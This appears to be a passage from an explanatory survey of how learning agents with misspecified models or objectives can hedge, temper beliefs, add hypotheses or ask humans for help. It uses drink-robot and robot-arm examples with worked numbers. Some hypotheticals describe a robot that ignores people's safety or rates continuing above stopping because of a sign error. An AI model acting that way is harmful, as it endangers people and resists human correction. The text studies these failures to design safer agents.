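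The ordinary score thus rewards a blend that predicts well even if each of its members predicts poorly. Such blends had misled the agent in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, where choosing η by the ordinary score left η near 1 and did not improve the predictions. In one version with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than standard Bayesian inference.

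SafeBayes picks a low η only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. The drink robot's posterior concentrates on "prefers coffee", which predicts better than "prefers tea". So SafeBayes would normally leave η at 1, and the robot would stay as confident as before, even though "prefers coffee" is wrong every evening. The method helps an agent that can't find the best hypothesis on its list, and the robot has already found it.

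Other methods choose η to make the agent's stated uncertainty accurate. According to *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024), one method refits the model many times on resampled data for every candidate η, which takes a lot of computation even in simple cases. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula that avoids the search. But one η may not suit every quantity the agent estimates. In simulations with a misspecified model, *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) found that as η was raised, the intervals became too narrow sooner for some parameters than for others.

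Tempering also does little for predictions once there is plenty of data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves this for settings where the posterior concentrates.

### Hedging against every hypothesis

An agent can also leave its beliefs alone and change how it values actions. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought such a rule into macroeconomics from control engineering. The agent imagines an opponent who changes the predictions of hypothesis θ to make action a turn out badly, but who pays a price for every change:

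value of a under θ = the minimum over distributions p of: E_p[u] + (1 ÷ λ) × D(p, θ)

Here u is the payoff and D is the KL divergence between the opponent's distribution and the original prediction. The number λ measures the agent's concern about misspecification. If λ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from the original prediction is so large that the agent simply maximises expected payoff under that prediction. If λ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst outcome that θ allows.

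Suppose bringing coffee unasked is worth +1 if the person wants coffee and −1 if she wants tea. Asking first always gets her the right drink but interrupts her, so it is worth 0.3. Under "prefers coffee", she wants coffee 80% of the time, so bringing it has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With λ = 1, the opponent lowers that chance to 35%, and the value, including the opponent's penalty, falls to 0.18. This is below 0.3, so the robot asks. Asking is the better choice because she actually wants coffee only 60% of the time, which makes bringing it unasked worth 0.2 on average.

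*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates this distrust of each hypothesis from doubt about the prior. The drink robot could be unsure whether the person prefers coffee or tea, and it could also doubt that a coffee lover orders coffee exactly 80% of the time. Seeing more orders settles which drink the person prefers, but it may not settle the doubt about the 80% figure.

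### Caution that depends on the fit

A fixed λ makes the agent equally cautious whether its hypotheses fit well or badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets λ depend on the data. The agent values an action by averaging the formula above over its posterior. (Lanzani credits Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors with the first rule derived from axioms that accounts for misspecification.) After t observations, it sets

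λ = L ÷ (c × t)

where L is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting unrestricted distribution than under the agent's best hypothesis. The constant c controls how strongly the agent reacts to a given misfit.

In the drink robot's log, a constant 60% coffee rate fits better than "prefers coffee" by 0.105 nats per order. With c = 0.1, λ is about 1.05 and the robot asks. If the person ordered coffee 78% of the time, the misfit would be only 0.0012 nats per order, λ would be about 0.012, and the robot would bring coffee without asking. The rule depends on the average misfit rather than the total evidence, so the robot doesn't ask about small errors that a sensitive check would eventually flag.

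In an example from Lanzani, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's only hypotheses are 90% and 40%. Since 40% is closer to the truth in KL divergence, an ordinary Bayesian agent ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. An agent that follows Lanzani's rule with c below 0.2 stays out instead. It still doesn't know that heads is more likely, so it misses the average of 0.2 per toss that betting on heads would earn.

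Lanzani proves that, for any tolerance ε, some value of c gives the agent two guarantees. Its long-run average payoff will be at most ε below the most it could secure whatever happens. If its hypotheses are almost right, that average will also be at most ε below the best it could achieve. The proof requires the same hypothesis to be best whatever the agent does. This excludes problems in which the agent learns about an action only by trying it, such as that of the robot that never brings tea. The right c also varies from problem to problem, so a designer can't choose one value for all tasks.

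How fast λ responds to misfit determines where a misspecified agent can settle:

- If λ shrinks relative to the average misfit, the agent can settle only on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern about misspecification.
- If λ grows relative to the average misfit, the agent ends up preparing for the worst case, even if its hypotheses are only slightly wrong.
- If λ stays proportional to the average misfit, the agent keeps a moderate caution that matches how badly its best hypothesis fits the results of what it does.

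An agent of the last kind may never settle on one policy. Lanzani's example is a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. The aggressive policy makes inflation more variable, but the bank's models leave out this effect. Under the conservative policy the models fit well, so the bank becomes less concerned about them and tries the aggressive policy. The models then fit badly, so the bank becomes concerned again and switches back. If c is small enough, neither policy can last. The bank has little reason to investigate, because in the long run it becomes nearly indifferent between the policies.

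Caution can also make a mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers ask more for better goods. The buyer already bids too low, and concern about misspecification favours an even lower bid, because a bid of zero has a certain payoff.

The most serious limit for an agent with a wrong objective is that the imagined opponent changes the probabilities of outcomes but not their payoffs. The robot arm's payoff doesn't include distance from people, so no λ would make the arm value it. The opponent also can't assign probability to outcomes that a hypothesis rules out, because the KL divergence would be infinite. The robot with Carey's sign error rates even the worst case it can imagine as better than stopping.

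### Hypotheses that leave some things open

A simpler way to be cautious is to choose the action with the best worst case over a fixed set of distributions. Van Oosten and Wang (2026) point out in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* that somebody has to specify the set, and that this rule alone doesn't determine how the set should change with new data.

In online posts in 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, which uses such sets as its hypotheses. A hypothesis can predict some things and leave others completely open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the results of one recommended action in each situation and allow anything to happen after any other action. The truth only has to lie inside one of the sets, so nobody needs to write a complete description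 of the world.

The agent's goal is more modest too. In a closely related setting, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) has the agent learn which set is right and measures its regret against the payoff that the right set guarantees in the worst case. Suppose the drink robot considers the hypothesis "she wants coffee on at least 90% of mornings", which leaves the evenings open. Bringing coffee in the morning is then worth at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the evening the robot can't rule out either drink, so its best guarantee is the 0.3 from asking. With 60 mornings and 40 evenings, this comes to an average of

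0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

A robot that always brings coffee averages 0.2, and one that knew the person's rule would average 1. The incomplete hypothesis does well because it doesn't cover the evenings, where the robot's original objectives were wrong.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard learning agents in the worst case. But such a guarantee holds only if the agent's set of distributions contains the true one. The set of all distributions does, but it guarantees the robot no more than the 0.3 from asking. A narrower set guarantees more but is more likely to exclude the true distribution. The agent must also score outcomes correctly, so leaving the person's behaviour open doesn't help a robot arm that gives no value to keeping its distance.

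### Adding hypotheses

Only a longer list of hypotheses could let the drink robot bring tea in the evening without asking. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the agent's probabilities when its list grows, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and preserves the ratios between those that remain. Their rule preserves the ratios between the old possibilities when new ones arrive:

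new P(A) ÷ new P(B) = old P(A) ÷ old P(B)

The "silent" version of open-minded Bayesianism rescales probabilities in the same way. The odds between the drink robot's two old objectives stay at a trillion to one, whatever it adds to its list.

The rule seems reasonable if the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, but a new possibility can change what old evidence means. Suppose a programmer points out that the kitchen may have had no tea in the mornings. If it had none, the 60 morning coffees would be no evidence of the person's taste, and the 40 evening teas would favour "prefers tea" by 4^40, or about 10^24 to one. Even if the robot gave the missing tea a prior of only 1%, it would reverse its conclusion after reconsidering its log. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds at a trillion to one in favour of coffee, because only the robot's awareness had changed.

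The robot could instead return to its prior, add the new possibility and recompute everything from the log. For this, the log must contain the original orders and their times. This method also allows hypotheses tailored to past data, a problem that Sterkenburg and de Heide designed their forward-looking agent to avoid.

Reverse Bayesianism also does not specify which possibilities to add or how much probability to give them. A robot can ask a person to teach it a missing feature, but an agent on its own has only its old hypotheses and data to work with.

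### Asking about a stated reward

Asking works best if the agent knows what to ask about. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan study a user who writes a reward function for a robot while holding wrong beliefs about the robot's world. In their example, one switch leads to a safe place and another to an unsafe one, and the user has confused the two. Any reward that would produce the right behaviour if her beliefs were correct produces the wrong behaviour in the real world, so there is no single "true" reward for the robot to find. It should try to learn her expectations instead, which here are the places it must reach and the places it must avoid.

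The method assumes that the robot knows the user's picture of the world as well as its own. It has three steps:

1. Work out which places every optimal plan visits in the user's picture, and which places no optimal plan visits. The first group contains all the places she wants the robot to reach, and the second all those she wants it to avoid, though both may contain places she doesn't care about.
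2. Look for a plan in the robot's own model that visits the whole first group and avoids the whole second group.
3. If there is no such plan, ask her about the places that cause the conflict, update the groups and try again.

Suppose someone rewards a robot for bringing coffee to her office and assumes it will go through the hall. If the hall is blocked and the only other route crosses the nursery, the robot asks whether it needs to visit the hall and whether it must avoid the nursery. She left the nursery out of the reward function, perhaps because she thought the robot would have no reason to go there.

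Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of grid world, with grids from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12. It needed an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than five minutes even on the largest. Plans from a simplified version of inverse reward design, which involved no questions, broke between about one and six expectations on average. The new method's plans broke none, because it returns a plan only if the plan satisfies every expectation. Otherwise, it reports that it has no solution.

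The tests used a correct list of expectations to answer the questions, but a real user might misunderstand the questions or answer carelessly. The robot's own model must also be correct and distinguish the places that matter.

### Asking before irreversible mistakes

When a mistake can't be undone, an agent may need help before it has any evidence that something is wrong. An untried action could turn out very well or disastrously, and trying it to find out is too dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Over a long enough period, they want the gap between the agent's total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's to approach zero, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

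In general, an agent provably cannot avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks its mentor for help. The proof represents every situation as a point on a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the others, so an agent that rarely asks must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks accumulate until a catastrophe is nearly certain, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

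The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If even the most similar one is too different, the agent asks again. It also asks occasionally at random times, which keeps its predictions accurate.

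In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

T^((2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if n = 1, but about 530,000 if n = 10. With ten dimensions the agent would ask on more than half of its steps, and a home needs far more than ten dimensions to describe.

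This agent never sees a reward and has no list of objectives, so it can't be missing the right one. It does have a list of policies, which must include the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent measures similarity perfectly. They compare this perfect measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If the robot arm's measure of similarity ignores people, reaching past someone's face will look just like reaching across an empty table, and the arm won't ask the mentor for help.

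### The regress of checks

Every response in this section needs a setting that somebody chooses in advance, such as η, c or the distance at which a situation counts as unfamiliar. The alarm also needs a threshold. Lowering it catches more errors but produces more false alarms, and if errors are rare, false alarms soon outnumber correct ones.

Suppose one task in 1,000 involves something missing from a robot's objective. The robot's check catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it catches 90 of the 100 real errors and raises 4,995 false alarms, about 55 for each error it catches. If the robot stopped at every alarm, it would interrupt its owner thousands of times for nothing. She would probably start to approve everything without reading it, or turn the check off. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 100 but catch only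 40 of the real errors.

Choosing between these thresholds requires knowing how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless interruption. That depends on what the person wants, which the robot may have misunderstood. A robot that places no value on her distance from the arm will underestimate the harm of missing that error, so it would set its threshold too high.

The robot could try to learn the threshold from experience, but it would have to know which of its past alarms were justified. If the person dismisses an alarm, the alarm may have been false, or she may have been busy. To interpret her reaction, the robot needs its model of her, which may be the faulty part. A second check could test that interpretation, but it would need a threshold too. Grünwald and van Ommen met a similar problem when they tried to choose η by the ordinary Bayesian score. They had introduced η for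 cases in which the model's assumptions fail, but the score relied on those same assumptions.

The response to an alarm can also be wrong. A robot arm that stops and waits while holding hot coffee over someone's lap may do more harm than one that finishes the movement. To choose a safe default, the designer has to foresee the situations in which the alarm will sound and know what the person would want in each. The verified shutdown module that Carey proposed avoids part of the regress because it works whatever the agent believes, but a person still has to notice the error and give the command.
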